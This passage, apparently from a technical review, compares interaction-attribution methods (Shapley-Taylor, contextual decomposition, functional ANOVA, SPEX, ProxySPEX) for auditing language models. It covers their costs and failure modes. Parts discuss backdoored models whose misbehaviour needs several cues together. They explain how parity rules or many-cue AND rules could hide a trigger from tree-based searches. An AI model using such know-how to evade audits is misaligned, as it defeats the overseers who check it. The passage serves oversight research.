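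Another weakness of matching against a hand-made circuit is that other good circuits may exist. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the connections found by ACDC with those found by EAP-IG, a more accurate variant of EAP. Of all the connections in either circuit, about 60% appeared in both for a model with 70 million parameters, and 28% for one with 1.4 billion. Hsu and colleagues themselves call the hand-made circuits an imperfect standard.

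CD-T has since run on newer models. Seth and colleagues count it among the six stable methods in their library, which they have tested on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They warn that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. CD-T's lead over EAP on three tasks in two small models may therefore not hold elsewhere.

A direct test of contextual decomposition's interaction scores would use a model with a known AND rule and a known OR rule, decompose each pair of inputs and check whether the scores have the correct signs. The ReLU example suggests that the result would depend on how the model learned to compute the rules.

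### The cost of a decomposition

According to Hsu and colleagues, one decomposition takes about as much computation as one ordinary model pass, and less than three times the memory. Sometimes it takes less computation, because the program can reuse activations from before the chosen component. But each group of features needs its own decomposition. Scoring all single features and pairs takes 136 decompositions for 16 features and 125,250 for 500. Adding every triple of 500 features would take another 20.7 million.

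Pairwise ablation takes almost the same number of model passes as contextual decomposition. With a fixed baseline, an auditor can run the model on the empty prompt, on each feature alone and on each pair, which takes 137 passes for 16 features. Contextual decomposition saves computation only compared with methods that average over many backgrounds. For a 15-word film review, it needs 120 decompositions, while Tsai and colleagues needed about 2,800 passes to estimate Shapley-Taylor scores by sampling.

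*DePass* (2025) takes a related approach that needs only one pass. It splits every activation into one part per input token, carries all the parts through the network together, and reads off a score for each token at the end. These scores add up to the model's output, but pairs of tokens get no separate score.

Pairwise ablation seems better for an overseer who wants to know the effect of deleting a cue. It takes about as much computation as contextual decomposition, its results can be interpreted directly, and it works without access to the model's weights. Contextual decomposition is more useful for tracing how one internal component affects another, though the reduction in computation can be modest. The first transformer version needed half as many passes as path patching, an older method that takes two passes to measure one component's direct effect on another.

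## Tests on models whose rules are known

Contextual decomposition can give the same AND rule an interaction of 10, 0 or −5, depending on how the network computes the rule and how the method treats the bias. It is easy to recognise 0 and −5 as misleading because the rule is known, but nobody can write out the rules of a large language model. An auditor can delete two sentences from a prompt and rerun the model, but the result depends on the baseline, and the auditor has no independent record of which considerations the model combined.

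Researchers therefore usually test faithfulness indirectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several common tests, which measure different things. One removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. Another keeps only those features and measures how much of the prediction remains. A third checks whether the scores add up to the total change in the output, which SHAP and the Shapley-Taylor index pass automatically because their scores always do. In the three-cue example, a method would pass the first test by ranking cues A and B above cue C, whether or not it detected the interaction between A and B.

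Researchers can instead test attribution methods on a model whose rule is known. They can build such a model by hand, but it may not resemble networks that learn from data. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small models on tasks with an exact rule until the models made no mistakes, an approach they call a grey box. Perfect accuracy is good evidence that a model follows the rule, but it does not show how the model computes it.

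### Two artificial languages

The models had to judge whether a string of symbols was well formed. The invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single symbol, so rough heuristics would not have been enough. The main results come from one-layer LSTMs with 20 hidden units, and transformers gave similar results.

In the first language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. Only the interaction between the first two symbols matters. In the second language, round and square brackets must nest correctly, as in "([])". Each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner.

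Jumelet and Zuidema scored each method by its average relative rank. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the other symbols. The correct partner scores 1 if it comes first, 0 if it comes last and a value in between otherwise. Ranking at random gives an average of about 0.5.

On the first language, the Shapley-Taylor index scored 0.83 when a vector of zeros replaced the removed symbols. It scored 1.00 when the replacements came from other strings, whether valid or invalid. Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, was much more sensitive to the choice of replacement, scoring 0.24 with valid strings and 1.00 with invalid ones.

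The table shows some of the results for brackets. Group ablation removes both symbols and measures the total change, which includes their separate effects as well as their interaction.

| Method | Zero vector | Other bracket type | Sampled independently | Sampled jointly | Sampled to fit the remaining brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
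| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |

### Why the baseline matters so much

The string "()[]" shows why swapping bracket types works so well. Let v be 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. Swapping one round bracket for a square one makes the string invalid, but swapping both gives "[][]", which is valid. With the other brackets unchanged, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the two round brackets and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for two brackets from different pairs. Averaged over all orders, the Shapley-Taylor score is 4/3 for matching brackets and 1/3 for the others.

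A zero vector is different because the model never saw a string with a missing bracket in training, and the grammar does not determine how the model should respond to one. If the model rejected every incomplete string, v would be an AND rule over all four brackets, all six pairs would score 1/6, and the matching brackets would not stand out. The actual result, 0.583, is not far above chance. The zero vector fails the validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

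Swapping bracket types requires knowing the language in advance, and it has no obvious equivalent for a sentence in a prompt. Sampling replacements to fit the remaining symbols is more general and worked nearly as well. This counts against the argument that an overseer should ignore neighbouring symbols when sampling replacements.

However, the test cannot reveal the main weakness of sampling to fit the context, which is that correlations in the data can appear as interactions in the model. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first bracket of "()" and is 1 if that bracket is round. The second bracket reveals the type of the first, so v is 1 if either bracket remains. If both types are equally common, v is 0.5 when neither remains. The interaction is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, even though the second bracket has no effect on the model's output. Jumelet and Zuidema's models and data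 follow the same grammar, so a method that detected the structure of the data would look just as accurate as one that detected the structure of the model.

The measure also uses only ranks, so a method can score 1 even if the interactions it reports have the wrong size or sign. An overseer needs to know both the size and the sign to decide whether deleting one cue is enough.

Jumelet and Zuidema left out contextual decomposition because its existing interaction versions could score only contiguous groups of symbols, and matching brackets can be far apart. The rules of CD-T, a later method, allow any set of features, but its main tests concerned circuits.

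### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, after training it to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. They used only sentences of at most 14 tokens so they could compute the Shapley-based scores exactly. In place of an answer key, they used each sentence's dependency tree, which links every word except the root to a parent, such as a subject to its verb. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent.

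No method scored above about 0.76 on English. The Shapley-Taylor index scored 0.741 with a zero vector, 0.708 with a padding token, 0.704 with independent sampling and 0.658 with joint sampling. The zero vector was its best baseline here after being its worst on brackets, while joint sampling came last after scoring 0.952 on brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema did not test sampling that fits the context on English because it would have needed another language model.

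They suggest that the difference arises either because results on artificial languages do not carry over to English or because RoBERTa relies less on dependency trees than expected. The data do not show which is right, because a dependency tree is a linguist's description of a sentence and the model need not use it. Agreement with the tree was also only weakly correlated (0.14) with the model's judgement of the sentence. Group ablation, which does not isolate interactions, had the highest score, 0.757.

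A method that is faithful on a small, controlled model may not be faithful on a large language model, and there is no established way to show that it is. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the *attribution generalisation* problem. An overseer therefore needs to retest a baseline that worked on one kind of model before relying on it for another.

### Later tests with known interactions

These experiments date from 2023. More recently, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tested interaction scores on mathematical functions and on models trained to reproduce them, using tabular data. Testing on both separates the interactions in the data from those a model has learned. On the trained models, 91–95% of the feature pairs ranked highest by established interaction methods were correct.

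In Oh's tests, finding the right pair of features was easier than determining how they combined. An interaction value alone never distinguished two features that substitute for each other from one feature that switches off another. For example, under the OR rule, the interaction of cues A and B is −10 because the second cue adds nothing. If cue A alone causes ten points of harm and an instruction to follow company policy cancels it, the interaction of A and the instruction is 0 − 10 − 0 + 0, which is also −10.

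The two cases differ because cue B alone causes ten points of harm, while the policy instruction alone causes none. Oh proposes labels that account for this difference, which identified substitution and switching off in about 75% of cases. Similar labels based on Shapley interaction values and the effect of the remaining features worked about as well. An overseer should therefore read a pair's score alongside the score of each feature in it.

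*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) keeps more of the structure of real language model data. It starts from the answers of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B for a set of personas, and generates datasets with real main effects but no interactions. It then shifts the answers by a known amount for a few combinations of persona attributes. In datasets without these shifts, any interaction a method reports is a false alarm. This is a good test of detection, but it cannot show whether a method reflects a model's internal computation, because the interactions are planted in the answers rather than in a model.

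Researchers can also check attributions against human labels. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX recovered more of the human-labelled groups of sentences needed to answer a question than third-order Faith-Shap did. But these labels mark what a person would need, and the model may have used something else.

### Functional ANOVA against Shapley methods

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared functional ANOVA with five Shapley-family methods. Its ANOVA method divides each input's range into bins and fits a mean, main effects and pairwise interactions to a network's outputs on the resulting grid. The paper applied this method to small networks that predict a number from a few inputs.

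The first dataset was artificial, with five on-off inputs and known pairwise interactions. The second contained airfoil noise measurements and also had five inputs. The third, kin8nm, is a standard regression dataset with about 8,000 examples and eight inputs. Kim and colleagues also tested eight-number summaries of the internal features of BERT and the image classifier ResNet-18.

The ranking score in the table measures how well a method identifies and orders the top five pairs, and the size score measures whether the interactions have the right magnitude. A perfect score is 1 for both.

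| Data | Ranking: ORACLE | Ranking: Shapley methods | Size: ORACLE | Size: Shapley methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.64 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Airfoil | 0.91 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.14 | 0.01–0.04 |
| kin8nm | 0.99 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.37 | 0.13–0.32 |
| ResNet-18 features | 0.72 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.04 | 0.05–0.12 |
| BERT features | 0.81 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.06 | 0.09–0.19 |

The answer key for the first three rows was itself a functional ANOVA of each network, so ORACLE's apparent win there reflects how well it approximated its own definition. This matters most for the size scores. In the three-cue example, the interaction of A and B is 2.5 under functional ANOVA with fair coins and 10 under the Shapley-Taylor index. Both values are correct, but a method that returned 10 would be scored as wrong against this key.

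The ranking results are also less certain than the averages suggest. On the airfoil data, ORACLE's 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 1.00) overlaps with that of the best Shapley method (0.59 to 1.00). The comparison lists Faith-Shap among the five methods tested against ORACLE but does not name the Shapley-Taylor index.

On the image and text features, the Shapley methods ranked pairs better even though the answer key favoured ORACLE. Kim and colleagues explain that these features mix many meanings, so treating the network's output as constant within each bin works poorly. They recommend ORACLE for tabular problems with a small or moderate number of meaningful inputs. The bins are a weakness of ORACLE more than of functional ANOVA in general. When an auditor masks words, each feature has only two values, kept or masked, and needs no bins.

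### Language and speech models without an answer key

Another approach compares a model's interactions with what linguists already know. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025) applies the Shapley-Taylor index to pairs of tokens in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a missing one. In both models, interactions became weaker as the two tokens moved further apart or further from the predicted token. The paper's other analyses therefore compare pairs at equal distances.

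Tokens in the same idiom, such as "kick the bucket", interacted more strongly than other pairs of tokens. They also interacted more strongly than tokens in familiar phrases whose words keep their usual meanings, such as "near miss", so the effect is less likely to come only from words often appearing together.

The results for syntax were much weaker. In GPT-2, tokens closer together in the dependency tree interacted more, but the correlations were only about −0.05 to −0.09. Even the strongest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. In BERT, some correlations were positive and others negative.

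*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, reported the opposite, that BERT relied more on syntax than GPT-2 did. Both versions used the same two models, but the first cut sentences off at 50 tokens and the second at 20. With the bracket language, an auditor could have used the grammar to tell which result was right. There is no such check here, so an auditor should not put much weight on either result.

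The speech results fit prior knowledge better. The 2025 study tested wav2vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, on about 20 minutes of recordings and removed sounds by replacing them with silence. Neighbouring sounds interacted more strongly at the boundary between a consonant and a vowel than at the boundary between two consonants. Phoneticians would expect this, because surrounding consonants shape how people pronounce a vowel.

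All these findings are correlations, as the study acknowledges, and none shows that the interactions are necessary for the model's output. The scores also omit the sign of each interaction, so they cannot distinguish redundancy from an AND rule.

### Comparing the three methods

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have trained language models to misbehave only when several separate cues are all present. Models can therefore learn this worrying kind of rule, an AND rule, and a useful comparison of the three methods would include it.

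Tsang and colleagues came closest to such a comparison in 2020. They tested two-way ANOVA, which covers main effects and pairs, on the same artificial functions as the Shapley-Taylor index. Both methods ranked the pairs perfectly on a function built from products of pairs. On the functions whose rules require 20 inputs to have particular values at once, ANOVA also did little better than chance, scoring 0.51–0.55 (chance is 0.5).

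ANOVA's failure is not surprising. If each variable takes its two values equally often, all 20 conditions hold in only about one of every million inputs, so the rule barely affects any average. A three-cue rule is much easier to find because all three cues appear together in one of every eight inputs.

The comparison with human ratings of film reviews also included a version of contextual decomposition that samples different contexts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, compared with 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor. However, it scored a phrase's whole contribution, while Shapley-Taylor scored only the interaction of a pair.

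That experiment did not include functional ANOVA, and no published study appears to run all three methods on one task. The rows below come from different tests, so their numbers are not comparable with each other.

| Method | What its scores are faithful to | Best available test | Result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | Average outputs under a chosen distribution of inputs | Kim and colleagues: five on-off inputs with known pairwise interactions | Ranking score of 1.00 | Rare combinations almost disappear, and results were near chance for rules that needed 20 inputs |
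| Shapley-Taylor index | Outputs on subsets of one input, averaged over orders of adding features, with a chosen baseline | Jumelet and Zuidema: matching brackets | Average relative rank of 0.999 with swapped brackets and 0.991 with sampling to fit the context | The rank fell to 0.583 with a zero vector, and order-two scores can be identical for rules that need two cues and rules that need three |
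| Contextual decomposition | The network's activations, as divided by the method's own rules | Hsu and colleagues: attention heads in circuits found by hand | ROC AUC of 97% for single heads, with no test of interaction scores | The same AND rule can have an interaction of 10, 0 or −5 |

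## Finding interactions in long prompts and what it costs

Jumelet and Zuidema kept their English sentences to 14 tokens so they could run the model on every subset of the input. Real prompts may have hundreds of sentences, and a sparse autoencoder may have a million features. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Subsets of any size |
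|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20.7 million | about 3 × 10^150 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 167 quadrillion | a number with 301,030 digits |

Exact Shapley-based scores require testing every subset of features (the last column), which limits them to about 20 features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* tests every subset only for inputs of up to 25 features. In one experiment, Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds to test a model with one set of its attention heads switched off. At that speed, testing every subset of 20 heads would take three weeks, and doing the same for 25 heads would take almost two years.

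### The sparsity assumption

SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few interactions have a large effect and that each involves only a few features. This lets it search for those interactions without scoring the rest.

Good evidence supports this assumption on ordinary text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) used only the largest 3% or 5% of a language model's interactions to predict its output almost exactly on every masked version of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that a few interactions were much stronger than the rest in a range of models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B.

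The second paper also sets out conditions under which a model must have few strong interactions. These include that no interaction exceeds some maximum order, and that the output does not fall too sharply, on average, as features are removed. A response that depended entirely on all ten of a set of cues could break the second condition, because masking any one of them would remove the whole effect. So sparsity seems a safe assumption about how models usually process text, but less safe for the unusual rules that an overseer may be looking for.

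### How SPEX works

SPEX looks for large Fourier coefficients, which are the fANOVA terms when each feature has an independent 50% chance of being masked. In the three-cue example, the coefficient for cues A and B is 2.5.

SPEX first sorts the groups of features into 256 bins, one for each possible label of eight binary digits. Each feature gets a random label, and each group gets a label that combines those of its members. A digit in the group's label is 1 if an odd number of members have a 1 in that position. SPEX then runs the model on 256 matching masks and uses a Fourier transform to turn the outputs into 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of all the groups with one label. A vast number of groups share each label, but if few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain just one large coefficient.

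To find which group that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with some features flipped, so that a masked feature returns and a kept one disappears. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features, so each repeat shows whether the unknown group does. For example, if a sum contains only the 2.5 for A and B, flipping A turns it into −2.5, while flipping C, or both A and B, leaves it at 2.5.

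If the group were known to have only one member, seven such questions would identify it among 100 features. To identify groups of up to five, SPEX uses 40 questions, chosen with a BCH code, a type of code designed to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Here the noise comes from the many small coefficients in the same sum, which can make some answers wrong. The basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed only if the number of wrong answers plus the size of the group is at most five, so it can tolerate three wrong answers for a pair but none for a group of five.

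Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another sum with only one large coefficient, which SPEX can then identify, so it repeats the process until it finds no more. SPEX uses three independent sets of labels because two large coefficients that fall in the same sum under one set will probably fall in different sums under another.

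Butler and colleagues say SPEX needs about 20,000 model passes for 100 features. In their own experiments, Kang and colleagues used 31,488 passes for inputs with 93 to 215 features (3 sets of labels × 256 masks × 41 versions, the original and 40 flips) and 43,008 for inputs with 974 to 1,992 features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 therefore adds only about a third more passes, although the number of pairs rises a hundredfold. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the passes can run in parallel.

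### What SPEX found

SPEX produces a formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. Researchers can calculate Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor scores and other indices from this formula without running the model again. Kang and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on film reviews and two sets of reading questions, HotpotQA and DROP. The table gives the average R² on new random masks.

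| Input | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Faith-Shap, order two | Shapley-Taylor, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow | too slow |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow | too slow |

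Shapley-Taylor was worse than guessing the mean at predicting outputs on random masks for reviews of 32 to 63 words, and it did not finish within 30 minutes on the reading questions. It was not designed for this kind of prediction, so the test is harsh, but the results do show that an auditor should not use Shapley-Taylor scores for it.

SPEX's large advantage over single-feature scores on short inputs shrinks on longer ones. On the DROP passages in the last row, it left about half of the variation unexplained. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, its formula contained only 82 terms on average, so most words had no term of their own. A word's absence from the formula therefore does not show that it had no effect on the model's output.

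SPEX can still pick out a specific combination from many candidates. One HotpotQA example had 128 sentences, which form 341,376 possible triples. The strongest triple SPEX found consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also gave the altered trolley problem to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found a strong three-way interaction among the words "you haven't yet", in a closing sentence about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence should have made the right answer easier to see. GPT-4o mini had failed about as often, but its main interaction involved "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so an auditor cannot assume that an interaction found in one model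 explains another.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, replaces the decoding with a simpler procedure:

1. Mask the features at random and run the model on each masked prompt.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree predicts the output by asking a series of questions about which features are present. Boosting adds many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.
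3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for film reviews and image captions.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the model's outputs by regression, if this improves predictions on masks left out of the fit.

A small tree shows how the third step works. The tree first splits on cue A and predicts 0 if A is absent. If A is present, it splits on cue B and predicts 10 if B is present and 0 otherwise. At the B split, the average of the two branches is 5 and half their difference is also 5, so this part of the tree has a constant term of 5 and a B term of 5. At the A split, averaging these terms with the zeros on the other branch gives a constant of 2.5 and a B term of 2.5. Half the difference between the branches gives an A term of 2.5 and an A–B term of 2.5. These are the fANOVA terms for the AND rule when fair coin flips determine which cues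 are present.

The number of masks is α × n × log₂(n), where n is the number of features and α is 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 256 features, that means 4,096 passes when α is 2 and 16,384 when α is 8.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and LASSO on four tasks. LASSO is a regression that gives each feature one score and sets many small scores to zero. It is a fair baseline because it predicts the model's outputs on masked inputs much better than SHAP, whose R² was often negative in Kang and colleagues' tests.

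| Task | Model | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 20 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 50 |
| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words | 50 |
| Image captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 |

The main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but the appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one. Either size is much smaller than the frontier models an overseer would most want to audit.

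On average, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks rose, while LASSO stopped, as one would expect if LASSO's remaining error came from interactions. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX on film reviews and image captions with about a tenth of the passes. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

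Another test compared how well each method identified the features whose removal would change the model's output the most. Removing the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO selected. This matters because an investigator may want to know which few sentences a harmful response relied on.

ProxySPEX can also treat training examples as features. Butler and colleagues applied it to an image classifier with 50,000 training images, using results from 300,000 models retrained in earlier research. It found groups of near-duplicate images whose effects overlapped, and images from different classes that together helped the classifier draw a boundary. Few auditors could afford to retrain a language model even once for this.

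### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads Llama-3.1-8B could do without. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and switched off 5,000 random sets of heads. For each set, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than both LASSO's and the best of 5,000 random sets. In a later overview, Butler and colleagues report that pruning could improve on the full model. But with only 111 questions, each question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

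In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, and most of them were between heads in the same layer. This suggests that scoring heads one at a time is riskier in later layers. But each experiment covered only three neighbouring layers, so it could not have detected interactions between distant layers, such as 2 and 31. Covering all 1,024 heads at the highest ProxySPEX setting would take 81,920 ablations, or about 39 hours at the same speed.

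### The hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX needs fewer passes than SPEX because it relies on an additional assumption, called hierarchy, that a large interaction usually comes with large effects from smaller groups of its features. A tree can then find the interaction one feature at a time.

To measure this, Butler and colleagues listed the largest coefficients for a prompt. For each group of features on the list, they removed one feature at a time and checked how many of the resulting smaller groups were also listed. For an AND rule with two cues, the constant, both single cues and the pair all have coefficients of 2.5, so the rate is 100%. Under the "exactly one" rule, only the constant and the pair have nonzero coefficients. The constant counts as a success by convention, and the pair fails because neither single cue is listed, so the rate is 50%.

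The rate was above 80% in 20 samples from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions. This is encouraging but narrow evidence for oversight. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text, and the inputs were ordinary reviews and captions. The coefficients came from SPEX, which was set up to find groups of up to about five features, so it could have missed larger groups.

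Part of the result also comes from the masking. Under the AND rule, cue A has no effect in an otherwise empty prompt, but it has a nonzero average effect under coin-flip masking because B is present half the time. Random masking therefore makes any small AND rule look hierarchical, regardless of the model's internals. This helps the search, but it makes a high rate weak evidence that the cues matter separately.

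Hierarchy fails for parity rules, in which the output depends on whether the number of cues present is odd or even. "Exactly one" is the two-cue version. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) explains why trees struggle with it. A tree is built by repeatedly splitting the data on the single feature most strongly related to the output. Under "exactly one", each cue looks irrelevant until the data has been split on the other, so there is no reason to start with either.

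Tan and colleagues prove that the number of samples such trees need to learn a parity rule grows exponentially with the total number of features. If the interactions build up so that each new term adds at most one new feature, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of that total, apart from some special cases. The proof assumes each feature is present or absent with equal probability, as in coin-flip masks. It also covers random forests, which average many trees. Butler and colleagues saw the same weakness in boosted trees when they simulated a function made of ten random five-feature parity terms.

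There is some reason to expect language models to favour hierarchical rules. Tan and colleagues point out that one simplified kind of neural network training struggles with the same functions as greedy trees. But they also cite other training methods that learn parity rules, and an attacker could deliberately train a model on a parity rule to hide a trigger from this kind of search.

SPEX does not have this weakness. A parity rule worth ten points has a single coefficient of size 5 for the whole group, which SPEX can easily detect if the group has no more than about five members. An auditor who suspects a planted trigger therefore has a reason to run the more compute-intensive search.

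### Rules with many cues

Large AND rules are a problem for both methods. Under coin-flip masks, a rule that adds c points when all k cues are present gives every subset of those cues a coefficient of c/2^k. This is because each cue can be written as (1 + s)/2, where s is +1 if the cue is present and −1 if it is absent, and multiplying k of these together gives 2^k terms, each with a weight of 1/2^k. The rule therefore produces nonzero coefficients at every order up to k, but each cue added to the rule halves them.

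The table shows what happens to a ten-point rule at ProxySPEX's highest setting for 256 features.

| Cues in the rule | Size of each trace | Masks that keep every cue, out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 512 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 16 |

Suppose the harm score varies across masks with a standard deviation of 5. The random error in a coefficient estimated from 16,384 masks is then about 5/√16,384, or 0.04. The traces of a five-cue rule are eight times that size and should be easy to find. An eight-cue rule leaves traces no larger than the error, and a ten-cue rule leaves traces a quarter of its size. Halving a trace quadruples the number of masks needed to detect it as reliably, so a search that uses little compute works well for small AND rules and poorly for large ones.

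*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proposes ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that was more accurate across 54 datasets and can handle more than 1,000 features. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees, but it calculates interaction scores directly from their branches, so it can use deeper trees. It can then use the trees' errors to estimate what they missed. In principle, this correction could recover a parity rule.

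The correction is least reliable for long inputs, where an auditor would need it most. The paper recommends it for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the order of the interaction. For triples among 256 features, that means many more than 65,536 masks. In tests on CLIP with 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

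### Removing a whole group

The check for interactions that takes the least compute is still MacLeod and colleagues' method, which compares the effect of removing features together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For 256 features, this takes 258 passes, compared with 16,384 for ProxySPEX at its highest setting.

This check works best where random masking is weakest, because it starts from the full prompt. If ten cues are all needed for ten points of harm, removing any one removes all ten points. The single removals add up to 100 points, but removing all the cues together changes the score by only 10. This gap grows with each extra cue, while the traces under random masking shrink. The check also detects the "exactly one" rule, for which the single removals add up to −20 and the joint removal changes nothing.

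After finding a mismatch, the auditor still has to find the features behind it. For a large AND rule, the single removals point to the cues. To find redundant cues, which single removals miss, the auditor could mask the prompt from the beginning, a longer stretch each time, until the harm disappears. The last feature masked is one of the redundant cues. The auditor can find it among 256 features in eight passes by halving the range at each step, then leave it masked and search for the other in the same way. This method works for a single OR rule but could go wrong if several rules overlap, and masking long stretches of the prompt may make the model behave oddly.

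An AND pair and an OR pair worth the same number of points can cancel out, so the check misses them. Repeating the check on random halves of the prompt helps, because each half has a 3 in 8 chance of containing exactly one of the two pairs in full, which would expose the mismatch. Five random halves would expose it about 90% of the time and add only five passes, because the auditor can reuse the results of the single removals.

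False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem, because a long prompt will almost always show some mismatch. The auditor would need to know how large the mismatch usually is for harmless prompts of the same kind before treating it as a warning.

### What each method costs

All these searches explain one output at a time. If an overseer used 16,384 passes to explain every response, the explanations would take thousands of times as much compute as the responses. That may be acceptable when investigating a serious incident or auditing a few dozen prompts before release, but not for monitoring a deployed model continuously. An overseer could use the group check more widely because it takes less compute, and reserve the full search for prompts it flags.

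The table compares the methods. The largest inputs come from different experiments, and a method that ran on a large input did not necessarily explain it well.

| Method | Model passes needed | Access needed | Largest input shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | One for each combination of feature values, or one for each sampled input if it stops at low orders | Outputs, or activations when explaining a model's internals | Ferrere and colleagues: 784 black-and-white pixels, with a limited set of terms. Arora and colleagues: three varied factors in language model prompts |
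| Shapley-Taylor index | 1,048,576 for exact scores with 20 features; about 2,800 for estimated pair scores with 15 | Outputs | Kang and colleagues: reviews of 32–63 words, with an R² of −0.30 |
| Contextual decomposition | One decomposition per group, each costing about as much as a pass: 136 for all single features and pairs among 16 features, 125,250 among 500 | Weights and activations | Hsu and colleagues: the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, with no pair scores |
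| Sparse search: SPEX | 31,488 for 93–215 features; 43,008 for 974–1,992 | Outputs | Kang and colleagues: reviews of 1,024–2,047 words, with an R² of 0.71 |
| Sparse search: ProxySPEX | 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 features | Outputs, plus the ability to switch off components when explaining a model's internals | Butler and colleagues: texts of up to 512 words, and 50,000 training images using retrained models |

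## Interactions among features and components inside language models

An auditor with access to a model's weights can score its internal parts instead of the words in a prompt. If the effects of those parts are additive, one score per part is enough. Butler and colleagues' pruning experiments suggested that attention heads mostly contribute independently in early layers and interact more in later ones. Ma and colleagues asked whether the effects of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are additive.

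### How far SAE features add up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, so the features combine additively at that layer. Later layers process this sum nonlinearly, so features can strengthen or cancel each other's effects on the output.

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 most active features and removed the features outside each subset. They fitted one score per feature on 256 of the subsets and used the scores to predict the model's behaviour on the other 128. The *SAE additivity residual* is the share of variation in that behaviour that the scores leave unexplained, or 1 − R². Because each feature had a 50% chance of being kept, the residual estimates the share of variance that functional ANOVA attributes to interactions.

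The main experiments tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, working out who received an object, and comparing numbers. With four smaller models included, the experiments covered 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and the median residual was positive in all of them. In a control whose response was linear by construction, the residual was zero to within rounding error.

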